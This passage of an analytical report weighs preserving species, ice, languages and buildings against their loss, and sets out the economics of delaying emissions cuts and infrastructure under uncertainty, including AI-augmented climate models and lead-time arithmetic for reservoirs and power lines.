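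Willa's genes have still not reached wild ferrets. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) had no plans to release Antonia or her kits into the wild, and two of the three clones have since died. Cloning doesn't fix the main threats to ferrets in the wild, which are disease and the loss of the prairie dogs they eat. The Service's *A New Generation Begins* calls cloning "not a replacement" for returning animals to the wild and protecting their habitat.

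The cranes in the previous section would be harder to bring back this way. Cloning by nuclear transfer doesn't work in birds, because the egg is mostly yolk and its nucleus is very hard to replace. Keepers can freeze crane sperm and use it years later, but they still need a living female, so frozen cells are useful mainly as a supplement to a guarded flock.

The number of animals sampled matters too. In 1999 Spanish biologists took skin from Celia, the last Pyrenean ibex, a kind of wild goat. She died in 2000, and a clone born in 2003 died within minutes because its lungs were malformed. Even a healthy clone could not have restored the ibex, since every clone of Celia would have been female. The Frozen Zoo holds cells from nearly a thousand species, according to Colorado Public Radio, while the Red List rates about fifty times that many as threatened.

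### What the dire wolf company made

In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Nobody had frozen any dire wolf cells, so the company read fragments of DNA from a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old, compared them with the genes of the grey wolf, and edited grey wolf cells to match in a few places. It cloned the edited cells and used dogs to carry the pups.

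The company made 20 edits in 14 genes. Fifteen copied dire wolf versions of the gene, and the other five were changes already known from dogs and wolves, chosen mainly to give a pale coat. The company estimates that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5% of their DNA, which means they differ at about 12 million of a wolf's roughly 2.4 billion letters. At nearly all of those positions, the pups still have the grey wolf's letter. A group of wolf and dog specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature concluded that the animals were neither dire wolves nor stand-ins for them. The company's chief scientist later agreed that they were grey wolves with 20 edits.

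The company argued that a species can be defined by how it looks, and that most of the 12 million differences probably have no visible effect. The second point is fair, but nobody knows which differences do matter. We can also learn little from the pups' size and colour about how dire wolves hunted or lived together. In the formula, *s* is very small here. Better tools could raise it, since AI may get good at predicting what each difference does, but no tool can read DNA that has completely decayed. The ferret had a better chance because someone froze its cells while they were still alive.

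### Ice, languages and buildings

Mountain glaciers trap dust, soot and bubbles of old air in yearly layers, and warming is erasing that record before the glaciers disappear. Swiss researchers drilled into a glacier on the Grand Combin in 2018 and again in 2020. The chemical traces were clear in the first core, but by the second, meltwater had washed many of them out, so it was too late to collect the full record even though the ice was still there.

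The Ice Memory Foundation, a European project, collects cores from threatened glaciers and ships them to Antarctica, where it opened a store in a snow cave in January 2026. The cave stays at around −50 °C without electricity, which protects the cores from freezer failures like the one at the University of Alberta in 2017, which melted about 13% of Canada's ice core collection.

Some of the ice is worth leaving unmelted for now, because a laboratory may learn more from it in 2040 than it could today. Dating very old ice from the krypton trapped in it used up hundreds of kilograms of ice in 2014, and now takes about one kilogram.

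Languages leave less room for delay. If a language's last fluent speaker is 85, she has about a one in ten chance of dying within a year, so putting off a recording by a year loses about a tenth of its expected value. Recordings also need translations. Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, survives on hundreds of clay tablets, but nobody understands the language. A linguist also has to ask the speaker, while she is alive, which sentences would be wrong as well as which are right.

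Good records can be enough to revive a language. The Wampanoag language of Massachusetts had no fluent speakers by the late nineteenth century. From the 1990s, Jessie Little Doe Baird and other linguists rebuilt it from letters, deeds and a Bible printed in 1663, and Baird's daughter grew up speaking it. They had to work out the sounds from related languages, so nobody can be sure the pronunciation matches the original. Records also need copies. The 2018 fire at Brazil's National Museum destroyed recordings of indigenous languages, some of which no longer had any speakers.

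Buildings are easier to record because they stay still. The art historian Andrew Tallon scanned Notre-Dame in Paris with lasers in 2010, nine years before fire destroyed its roof, and other surveyors had measured the medieval roof frame. Restorers used these records, and the cathedral reopened in December 2024. A laser scan records the shape of a beam to within millimetres, but not the wood inside it. The growth rings, which historians could have used to work out when and where the oak grew, now survive only in the charred timbers.

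### What storage leaves out

Much of the value of an animal or a language lies in how individuals learn from one another. Captive-bred whooping cranes had no parents to show them the way south, so for about fifteen years conservationists led young birds there with ultralight aircraft. The birds learned the route but raised few chicks, and the government ended the scheme. Captive ferrets also survive better in the wild if they have first practised on live prairie dogs.

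Stored samples also stop adapting. A wheat variety frozen in 1985 has not been exposed to the diseases that have spread since, while the same variety in farmers' fields has had forty years of selection for resistance to them. The frozen copy may be better when breeders want an old trait that farmers have since bred out. For most purposes, though, a planner would want both, and the copy in the field disappears if farmers stop growing it. FAO found that surveys rated about 6% of farmers' traditional varieties as threatened worldwide, and at least 18% in half of the regions it covered.

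### Preserving brains

Some people apply the argument for storage to themselves. Cryonics organisations preserve a customer's body or brain after death, for prices from under $30,000 to more than $200,000, in the hope that later medicine can revive the person or a computer can run a copy of the mind. Customers who value another life very highly may think even a tiny chance is worth the price, since they would otherwise lose everything.

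In 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a whole pig's brain so well that the connections between its cells were visible throughout under an electron microscope. However, the method uses a fixative that kills the tissue. Small pieces of brain have resumed electrical activity after freezing and thawing, but no one has revived a whole mammal's brain from such temperatures, let alone shown that memories survive. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists, the median estimate was about a 40% chance that at least some memories could in principle be read from a preserved brain's structure. That estimate doesn't cover how well a brain can be preserved after an ordinary hospital death, whether anyone will pay to revive strangers, or whether a copy would be the same person.

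The organisation also has to last. In the 1970s a cryonics company in California ran out of money, and nine of the bodies in its care thawed in a cemetery vault.

### Whether a copy makes the loss easier to accept

A stored copy carries the same political risk as a flock kept in pens, because people may decide that losing the original is acceptable. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a fully insured driver takes less care. Critics raise the same concern about promises to remove carbon from the air later.

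How much harm it does depends on how good the copy is. Suppose a species has a probability *p* of dying out, and that a stored copy would recover a share *k* of its value on average, allowing for the chance that nobody ever uses it. If the copy makes people careless, the probability of extinction goes up. Leaving aside the cost of storage, the copy does more harm than good once the increase is larger than

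*p* × *k* / (1 − *k*)

With a 30% chance of extinction and a stored copy that would recover 10% of the value, carelessness that raises the chance of extinction by only 3.3 percentage points cancels the benefit of the copy. If the copy would recover 95%, as the frozen seeds of a wheat variety might, some benefit would remain even if carelessness made extinction certain. Moral hazard is therefore a weak objection to seed banks and a serious one to counting on cloned animals.

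There is little direct evidence on how careless people become. Days after the dire wolf announcement, the American interior secretary, Doug Burgum, whose department includes the Fish and Wildlife Service, praised de-extinction as a foundation for conservation and complained that species rarely leave the endangered list. Conservationists took this as a sign that the government would use the technology as an excuse to protect less habitat. But his remarks don't show that the wolves changed his position, since he may have wanted weaker protection anyway. In the ferret programme, by contrast, cloning has run alongside breeding, releases and habitat work, and the agency in charge keeps saying that cloning can't replace them.

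Refusing to store anything would be a bad way to avoid the problem, because a copy costs little and nobody can make it later. It is better for officials to ignore the copy when they decide how much protection a species needs. The Red List already does this for animals, classing a species that survives only in captivity as extinct in the wild and one that survives only as frozen cells as extinct. A government could also pay for storage from a separate budget, so that a ministry doesn't lose prairie funding by freezing a ferret's cells.

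## Greenhouse gas emissions: what each year of delay adds

If the world starts cutting emissions a year late, it can still make the same cuts, but another year's carbon dioxide will already be in the air, and part of it will stay there for thousands of years. By contrast, a city that replaces its water plant a year late still gets the same plant.

### Why carbon dioxide adds up and methane fades

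Methane, which escapes from gas pipes, rice fields and cattle, traps far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. But it breaks down in the air after about twelve years on average, so only about 14% of today's methane will remain in 24 years, and less than 2% in fifty. If emissions stayed constant, the amount of methane in the air would eventually level off, because it would break down as fast as it was released.

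Carbon dioxide doesn't break down like this. It mostly moves into plants, soil and seawater. The land and oceans took up 49% of the carbon dioxide people emitted over the past decade, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The oceans will absorb much of the rest over the coming centuries, but some will still be in the air long after that.

Warming from carbon dioxide depends on the total that people have ever emitted, and hardly at all on when they emitted it. This is because the oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide after emissions stop, which cools the planet, but they also take up less heat, which warms the surface. The two effects roughly cancel out, so the temperature stays close to where it was when emissions stopped. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, estimated that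 every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

### What a year's delay adds

Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), a yearly tally by an international team of scientists, projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year. If every country keeps its plan for cutting emissions but starts a year late, the total rises by one year's emissions at today's rate. The extra warming is

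43.3 × 0.45 / 1,000 ≈ 0.02°C

A five-year delay adds about 217 billion tonnes and 0.1°C.

Each year of delay now adds about as much to emissions as the year before. Emissions grew by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before. Fossil fuel emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the war with Iran cut oil use, but peat fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia have pushed total emissions above last year's 42.8 billion tonnes. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) reports that Corinne Le Quéré, one of the scientists behind the tally, expects fossil emissions to rebound once the oil tensions end.

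A government that starts cutting emissions late has to cut them faster to keep warming below a given limit. CSIRO reports how much carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes 1.5, 1.7 and 2°C. Suppose the world cuts emissions in a straight line from 43.3 billion tonnes a year to zero.

| Limit | Carbon dioxide left to emit (billion tonnes) | Years to reach zero, starting now | Years to reach zero, starting in five years |
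|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 7 | Already over the limit |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 24 | 14 |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 48 | 38 |

Waiting five years shortens the time available for the cuts by ten years, so emissions have to reach zero five years earlier than if the cuts had started immediately.

These budgets imply more warming per tonne than the IPCC's figure because they also allow for warming from methane and other pollutants. Warming rises from 1.5 to 2°C over 885 billion tonnes of emissions, which is about 0.56°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. At that rate, a year's delay adds about 0.024°C.

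### Taking the carbon back out

Companies that use machines to filter carbon dioxide out of the air usually charge several hundred dollars a tonne or more, and hope to lower the price to about $100. At $100 a tonne, removing the emissions added by a five-year delay would cost about $22 trillion, or 16% of world output in 2020. At $500 a tonne, it would cost $108 trillion.

The industry is also tiny. Global Carbon Budget reports that new removal methods, not counting tree planting, offset less than thirty minutes of fossil emissions each year. That is at most about 2.2 million tonnes a year, so removing 217 billion tonnes would take roughly 100,000 years. An industry a thousand times as large would still need a century. New forests remove much more, but they currently offset only about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation, and a fire can release their carbon.

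The United Nations declared in September that the world would miss the 1.5°C target within years, according to Gulf News. Scientists now want to keep the overshoot short and bring the temperature back down. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide should cool the planet by roughly as much as emitting one warmed it, though removal is slightly less effective in models.

Some of the damage would last even if the temperature came back down. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues found in 2024 that lowering the temperature after an overshoot would lead to less long-run sea-level rise than leaving the temperature at its peak, but wouldn't undo the rise that the overshoot had caused. The IPCC expects 70–90% of tropical coral reefs to disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C. Any species that died out with the reefs would not return if the oceans later cooled.

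### Emissions that existing plants will cause

Some future emissions are already likely because people have built the power stations, factories and vehicles that will cause them. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that existing equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its remaining life if owners ran it as they had in the past. The estimate ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion, depending on how long and how heavily owners use the equipment. Power stations then planned or under construction would add about 188 billion.

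Owners can close a coal plant early, but they are much harder to persuade once they have paid for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that power from a new coal plant costs $70 a megawatt-hour, of which $40 is fuel and other running costs, while clean power costs $60. Before the plant is built, clean power is $10 cheaper, so the government needs no carbon tax to prevent construction. Once the plant is running, the construction money is already spent, so the owner compares $60 with $40. If the plant emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, the government then needs a carbon tax of about $22 a tonne to close it.

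A large coal plant that runs 60% of the time emits about 4.7 million tonnes a year, or 190 million over forty years. Closing it a year later therefore adds 4.7 million tonnes, but allowing a new one to be built may add forty times as much.

### Two irreversible choices that pull in opposite directions

Clean equipment is a sunk cost too. A company that replaces its furnaces with cleaner ones can't get the money back if climate damage turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But if the damage turns out to be severe, the carbon dioxide can't be removed cheaply, which is a reason to act now. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the damage that early action prevents a "sunk benefit" and points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects. Ignoring the sunk cost favors adopting a policy too soon, while ignoring the sunk benefit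 favors adopting it too late.

The economist Charles Kolstad tried to find out which effect is stronger. In his 1992 model, as Pindyck describes it, pollution is permanent and people learn more about the damage between two rounds of cuts. If the cost of cutting isn't sunk, faster learning means that people should emit less now. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning could mean that they should emit either more or less now. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) sets out the same tension in theory. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), Kolstad used another model and found that the build-up of greenhouse gases had no significant effect. He suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it would keep more options open.

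Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, favored waiting more strongly. Many economists had argued that people should cut emissions more today if they expected to learn more about the damage later. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the conditions economists had used to prove this. They then added learning to an existing climate model and found that, for most values they tried, people should cut less now if they expect better information.

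A small invented model shows how that can be right even though the carbon is permanent. In each of two periods, people gain *e* − *e*²/2 from emitting *e*, so they would emit 1 if it did no harm. The harm is *d* × *S*²/2, where *S* is the total from both periods and *d* is either 0 or 2 with equal odds. A planner who never learns *d* should emit one-third in each period, a cut of 67%. If she will learn *d* before the second period, she should cut by only 50% in the first, because she can make up for emitting too much by emitting less later. In the second period, she should emit 1 if carbon is harmless and nothing if it is harmful.

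The permanence of carbon matters more when the news could be so bad that stopping all emissions isn't enough. Suppose instead that *d* has a 10% chance of being 10 and is otherwise 0. If it is 10, the planner will want to remove carbon from the atmosphere. She should cut emissions by only 17% in the first period if the model includes carbon removal, but by 50% if it doesn't. So a planner who counts on future removal will emit far more now, and will be unable to correct the mistake if removal never becomes practical.

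Pindyck's own example also favors waiting. Society can pay $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tonnes a year for good. Each tonne in the air does $20 of harm a year, but that figure moves up and down unpredictably by about 20% a year. The harm avoided is worth $2.5 billion today, so the policy has a net present value of $0.5 billion. But being free to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so society should wait. If the harm isn't expected to grow, society should act once the yearly harm per tonne reaches

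*θ** = *γ*/(*γ* − 1) × *k* × *r* × (*r* + *δ*)

where *k* is the cost of ending one tonne of yearly emissions ($6,667 here), *r* is the discount rate (4%) and *δ* is the share of the pollutant that disappears each year (2%). The first factor is the multiple that uncertainty adds in his investment rule, and it is again 2. Society should therefore wait until the harm reaches $32, although the ordinary rule would recommend acting at $16.

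It's worth waiting longer when the pollutant fades faster, but there is still a case for waiting when it never fades. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold would be about $66 for a gas that disappeared as quickly as methane and about $21 for one that never disappeared.

Pindyck's result depends on strong assumptions. Harm rises in proportion to the amount of pollution, so there are no sudden catastrophes, and society has to cut everything at once or nothing. When he let society cut gradually, uncertainty made the first cut smaller but didn't eliminate it. Under his formula, with a factor of 2, any cut that costs less than half of its expected benefit should go ahead now. If the harm varied by 40% a year instead of 20%, the cost would have to be below about 27% of the benefit.

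Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argued that the case for delaying irreversible steps applies more widely than earlier papers had claimed. That doesn't settle whether to delay emissions cuts, because burning coal and building a clean plant are both irreversible. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) still calls the combined effect ambiguous. In most of these models, uncertainty about damage is a reason to postpone expensive cuts but a poor reason to postpone cheap ones.

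### A climate model with AI in it

These models all dealt with learning how much harm climate change will do. AI adds uncertainty about how fast the economy will grow and how cheap clean technology will become. Economists often study climate policy with DICE, which combines a simple model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) explains that DICE calculates the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm done by one more tonne of emissions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI industry to the 2023 version of DICE.

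In their model, AI affects the climate in four ways. It makes the economy grow faster by speeding up innovation and replacing workers with machines. Its data centres use energy. It helps other industries cut emissions, by about 3 billion tonnes in 2035. It also helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings. At 3°C of warming, unlimited AI would reduce climate damage from 3.12% of world output to 1.81%.

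One study compared two futures. If AI is about as important as earlier computer technology, income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the long run, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI. If AI is as important as the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. With today's weak climate policies, emissions in 2100 are 61.8 billion tonnes without AI, 76.2 billion in the first case and 111.1 billion in the second. AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the first case and 0.8°C in the second, which brings total warming to 4.2°C.

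In the larger case, most of the extra emissions come from computing, which adds 40.4 billion tonnes in 2100, and faster growth adds 21.2 billion. AI's help to other industries cuts only about 12 billion. Climate damage and the cost of climate policy cancel out about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest case and a quarter in the larger one. With the best carbon tax, they cancel out only 3.6% in the modest case and 1.1% in the larger one.

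The best carbon tax depends on governments' goals. The table shows the tax Ye and colleagues calculated, in dollars per tonne, first for governments that weigh costs against benefits and then for those that insist on keeping warming below 2°C.

| | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added AI | 69 | 132 | 356 |
| Modest AI | 53 | 105 | 291 |
| AI like the Industrial Revolution | 36 | 105 | 557 |
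| No added AI, 2°C limit | 105 | 222 | 524 |
| Modest AI, 2°C limit | 98 | 226 | 521 |
| AI like the Industrial Revolution, 2°C limit | 171 | 677 | 481 |

If governments weigh costs against benefits, AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution roughly halves today's optimal carbon tax but raises the tax in 2100 by more than half. The near-term fall probably comes from adaptation and growth. The model discounts future harm more heavily when future people will be richer, and its yearly discount rate is about 3.5% when incomes grow by 1.8% a year and 6.6% when they grow by 4.1%. At those rates, $100 of harm fifty years from now is worth $18 or $4 today. If governments instead keep to the 2°C limit, faster growth doesn't justify a slow start on cutting emissions, and today's tax rises from $105 to $171.

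Ye and colleagues solved the two futures separately, and in each the planner knows from the start which kind of AI is coming. The model has no uncertain arrival date and no learning, so it can't show whether waiting for better AI forecasts is worthwhile. But the lowest figure for 2025 is $36, so every cut that costs less than that makes sense whichever kind of AI is coming. The weak policies in the model amount to a world average carbon tax of only about $7 today.

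That $36 is far from certain. With other estimates of climate damage, the 2025 tax in the industrial-revolution case ranges from $19 to $313, so the damage estimate affects the tax much more than AI does. Technical choices matter too. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* reports that calculating in ten-year steps instead of yearly ones raised the best tax in an earlier version of DICE by up to about 50%.

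The model also leaves out the kind of AI that many technology leaders expect. AI can lower emissions by at most 10% in the main version, and the model's growth rate of 4.1% a year in 2100 is far slower than a century of progress in a decade. Ye and colleagues don't model the energy industry separately, so AI in the model can't invent a power source that replaces coal within a few years.

### The claim that AI will solve climate change

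In 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, said the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the same year that achievements such as fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace.

The best evidence for this view comes from estimates of what AI could do with existing technology. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Nicholas Stern and others estimating that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. The International Energy Agency estimated 1.4 billion, not counting any breakthroughs. Even that lower estimate is more than four times the emissions of data centres around 2020, which were no more than about 330 million tonnes. AI may also find better batteries, or cheaper materials for capturing carbon.

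These savings don't include the emissions from a larger economy. Ye and colleagues calculated that AI would have to lower the carbon intensity of the world economy by 28% in the modest case and 90% in the larger one to cancel out the emissions it causes. Sweden, which has had a high carbon tax for decades, took 26 years to achieve a fall comparable to 90%. This is a strong argument against expecting AI to lower emissions without climate policy, but it doesn't refute Schmidt, who is betting on inventions that the model excludes.

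Timing is a more serious problem for his bet. At today's rate, people will emit another 520 billion tonnes by 2038, Ord's median date, which is slightly more than the budget for 1.7°C. If AI then provides perfect clean technology and the world takes twenty years to replace its power stations, vehicles and factories, that would add another 433 billion tonnes, for a total of 953 billion and about 0.43°C of extra warming. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, the median for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the budget for 2°C will run out at about the same time.

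Delaying emissions cuts in the hope that AI will help later therefore relies partly on carbon removal, which has physical limits. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air, and separating a tonne of it takes at least 125 kilowatt-hours of energy, whatever the machine's design. Removing the emissions from a five-year delay would take at least 27,000 terawatt-hours, nearly as much electricity as the world generates in a year. Today's machines need more than ten times the minimum. Other methods, such as spreading crushed rock that reacts with carbon dioxide, avoid this limit but involve mining and moving billions of tonnes of rock.

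A planner can use the social cost of carbon to judge how much to rely on cheap removal. In DICE without the added AI, and with weak policies, a tonne emitted in 2025 does $84 of harm, and removing a tonne in 2050 prevents $166 of harm. If removal costs $100 a tonne in 2050, each tonne removed brings a net gain of $66, worth about $32 today at a 3% discount rate. If removal at that price were certain, the net harm from emitting a tonne now would fall from $84 to $52. With a 30% chance, the figure used for the cranes, it falls only to about $75. Even a 30% chance of removal at $20 a tonne lowers it only to $63. The hope of better technology therefore justifies skipping some of the most expensive cuts, but most of the others are still worth making.

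### Which cuts can wait

If each tonne emitted does $84 of harm, the emissions from a year's delay do about $3.6 trillion of harm, but countries would also save money by making the cuts later. Whether a particular cut should wait depends on its cost and how fast that cost is falling.

Suppose a new kind of steel furnace costs $1,000 for each tonne of yearly emissions it permanently ends, and its price is falling 10% a year. At 3% interest, the earlier rule for falling costs sets a threshold of 13% of the price, or $130. The benefit is $84, so the steelmaker should wait about four years, until the furnace costs less than $646. If the price isn't falling, the threshold is $30 and the company should buy it now. Building insulation that costs $200 per yearly tonne is worth installing now even if its price is falling 10% a year.

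Solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s largely because manufacturers learned by making more of them. But if every steelmaker waits for cheap furnaces, the furnaces may stay expensive. Governments can avoid this by paying for a few early plants while the rest of the industry waits.

Repairing gas leaks is often cheap enough to do now, because companies can sell the gas they save. A late repair does less permanent harm than a late cut in carbon dioxide, since most of the leaked methane will be gone within a few decades. But the delay adds warming in the years when the global temperature rise is likely to be passing 1.5°C.

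Decisions about new coal plants are the most urgent, because a plant approved during a year's delay can emit for forty years. A government that expects AI to make clean power very cheap has even more reason to refuse permission, since the plant may have to close before it has paid for itself. Clean replacements also take years to connect to the grid, so planning them can't wait until the old plants are due to close.

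Preventing deforestation can't wait, for the sake of the climate as well as species. Permanent clearing releases about 3.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a replanted forest takes decades to reabsorb that carbon.

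## Infrastructure: lead times and the last safe date to start

Postponing a large construction project can be a bad mistake for a town that will run out of water in eight years and needs fifteen to build a reservoir. Such projects seem the easiest long-term investments to postpone because they are expensive, last for decades, and can't be moved or sold if the owner regrets them. AI might also make them cheaper to build or change how many people need them. Those are good reasons for the city with the old water plant to wait.

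### When a replacement can wait

The new water plant can wait because the old one still works and is cheap to maintain, while the new one would be expensive and hard to resell. If the old plant were likely to fail next winter, waiting could leave the city without a working plant. If the city were buying a standard warehouse, it could resell the building, so committing early would be much less risky.

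Delaying the replacement of an old asset usually means paying to keep it running. Suppose the old plant needs repairs to last another ten years. The new plant, as before, costs $100 million and has a net present value of $15.6 million if the city builds it now. Building it in ten years is worth only $11.6 million today, so if the city would learn nothing by waiting and the price would not fall, it should replace the plant now. But if there is a one in four chance that AI will have halved the cost of construction by then, waiting is worth $20.9 million on average before repairs, and the city should pay up to $5.3 million for them. If the chance is one in two, it should pay up to $14.6 million.

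### The last safe start

A project's lead time runs from the decision to go ahead until the first use, so it includes design, permits and waiting for parts as well as building. The rule that limits waiting is

last safe start = date of need − lead time

Until that date, the planner can wait without interrupting the service, so she can use the earlier calculations of option value unchanged. After it, each further year of waiting adds a year without the service.

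Prices and waiting times for the power transformers and cables used in electricity grids almost doubled in four years, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. Companies told the agency that they now wait two to three years for cables, up to four for large transformers and more than five for the direct-current cables that suit long distances. A utility that needs a large transformer in 2031 could once have ordered it in 2029. It now has to order in 2027, so its last safe date to start is two years earlier.

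Those figures are for parts, and a whole power line takes much longer. NS Energy reports that the IEA still considers permitting the main cause of delay, particularly in advanced economies. The developers of SunZia, a roughly 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and began building in 2023.

Other kinds of infrastructure have missed their dates by years after work began or governments approved it.

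| Project | First planned opening | Actual or expected opening |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, a nuclear reactor in the United States | 2016 | 2023 |
| Flamanville 3, a nuclear reactor in France | 2012 | Connected to the grid in December 2024 |
| High Speed 2, a railway from London to Birmingham | 2026 | Later than 2033, the government said in June 2025 |

These are notorious cases, and a planner who treated them as typical would start everything too early. Chinese companies often build a reactor in about six years. Bent Flyvbjerg's records of thousands of large projects give a better idea of the average. He found mean cost overruns of 120% for nuclear plants, 39% for railways, 20% for water projects and 8% for power lines. Power lines seem to go roughly to plan once construction starts, and most of the uncertainty about their opening date comes before that.

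Water supply projects can take the longest of all. England has not completed a major reservoir since 1992. Thames Water proposed one near Abingdon in 2006, the government turned it down in 2011, and the company now hopes to open it in 2040.

Since lead times are uncertain, planners need a margin. If a reservoir takes fifteen years on average, with a standard deviation of four, a town that starts fifteen years before it needs the water has an even chance of finishing late. To be 90% sure of finishing on time, it has to start about twenty years before.

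### Three years of waiting and ten years without water

Suppose, with invented figures, that a town's licence to pump from its river expires at the end of 2034 and a replacement reservoir takes fifteen years. The last safe start was the beginning of 2020. If the town starts in January 2027, the reservoir will open in January 2042, so the town can no longer avoid seven years without a proper supply. If the council waits three more years to see how AI develops, the reservoir will open in 2045 and the gap will be ten years.

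During the gap the town spends $40 million a year on tankers and temporary equipment. Waiting three years adds three more years of this spending, from 2042 to 2044, which cost $72.6 million in today's money. The reservoir costs $300 million, with $15 million for design and permits at the start and $285 million for construction three years later. Paying all of it three years late saves $23.4 million. If the town still needs the reservoir, waiting costs it a net $49.2 million.

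If AI makes the reservoir unnecessary, and the council learns this within three years, waiting saves it the $15 million for design and permits. The council should therefore wait only if it thinks the chance of this is above 77%. The threshold is this high because most of the early work on a reservoir is paperwork, which costs little to abandon. If the council had to commit the whole $300 million on the first day, the threshold would be 14%.

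AI might also speed up construction, but a town that started early would still get its reservoir sooner. Suppose transformative AI arrives at the start of 2038, Ord's median year, and triples the speed of whatever work remains. A reservoir begun in 2027 would already have eleven years of work done and would open in 2039, while one begun in 2038 would open in 2043.

### Why long lead times can make uncertainty a reason to hurry

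In 1987 Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck modeled projects that take time to build. The investor pays in stages, no faster than a fixed rate, and earns nothing until the project is finished. Each payment buys the right to make the next, and the investor can stop if the project's value falls. The value needed to justify continuing is highest at the start and falls as the remaining cost shrinks. A government may therefore be right to finish a half-built railway that it would be wrong to begin. If a line costs $10 billion and will be worth $7 billion, nobody should start it, but once $5 billion has been spent, finishing it costs only $5 billion more.

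Long construction also makes the finished asset worth less today. If a completed line pays its owner 6% of its value each year, the right to own it in six years is worth about 70% as much as owning it now. Majd and Pindyck concluded that the ordinary net-present-value rule could lead to far too much investment even when uncertainty is moderate.

Pindyck later studied projects with uncertain costs, using the example of whether to start or continue building a nuclear plant in the 1980s. Some of that uncertainty, such as how much work the job will take, goes away only as building proceeds, which is a reason to begin. Uncertainty about the price of labor and materials resolves whether or not anyone builds, so it favors waiting. The same is true of uncertainty about whether AI will make construction cheaper.

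Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange (1996) found that lead times can also reverse the usual advice to wait. The earlier bad-news principle, under which good news doesn't affect the decision to wait, relies on an unstated assumption that a planner who waits for good news can have the finished project as soon as the news arrives, which is impossible if the project takes six years to build.

Suppose a power line costs $100 million and takes six years. The company pays $8 million now for permits, land and a place in the queue for transformers, and $92 million in year three, when building starts. The line then brings the same benefit every year from year seven on, indefinitely. In year three, before paying the $92 million, the company learns how large the benefit will be and can cancel. If it does nothing until then, the line can't open until the end of year nine. The table gives the net present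 value in millions of dollars at a 3% discount rate. Where there are two possible benefits, they are equally likely.

| Yearly benefit ($ million) | Start now | Wait three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 19.5 | 17.8 |
| 2.5 or 5.5 | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| 0 or 8 | 61.6 | 60.0 |

With no uncertainty, the company should start, because delay only postpones a good project. With a little uncertainty it should wait, and with more, starting is again the better choice, although the average benefit is 4 in every row.

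Waiting saves the company $4.3 million on average in both uncertain cases, because half the time it never pays the $8 million and otherwise it pays later. The saving doesn't depend on how bad the bad news is, because the company cancels after any bad news. Greater uncertainty does raise the cost of waiting, because it makes the good case better, and in the good case the company gets its line three years late. That delay costs $2.9 million on average when the good benefit is 5.5 and $5.9 million when it is 8.

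The result depends on both the long lead time and being able to abandon the project cheaply. If the company could build the line overnight, it would collect $4 million a year until the news arrived, and greater uncertainty would always favor waiting. Waiting would be better by $4.8 million in the second row and by $42.9 million in the third. If the line took six years but the company had to pay the full $100 million on the first day, waiting would also be better, by $44.8 million in the third row. In Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, the price moves continuously, and the firm limits its losses by abandoning the project when the price falls too far.

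*Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* solves a modified version of their model and finds the same pattern as the table. With a short lag, uncertainty discourages investment. With a long enough lag, the profit a firm requires before investing first rises with uncertainty and then falls. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that, with very long lags and a discount rate of zero, the best plan is exactly the one the planner would choose if the future were certain. Nobody has a discount rate of exactly zero, but a government with a low one and a twenty-year lead time may not lose much by planning for its central forecast.

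Great uncertainty about AI is therefore a poor reason to delay applying for permits for a line or a reservoir, though it may be a good reason to delay construction.

### What AI could do to interest rates

Most infrastructure pays for itself over decades, so its value depends heavily on the interest rate. The city's water plant is worth building at the 3% used so far, but at 4% it loses $1.0 million.

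Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting transformative AI should push rates up. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have none. Both want to borrow more and lend less, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule,

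*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

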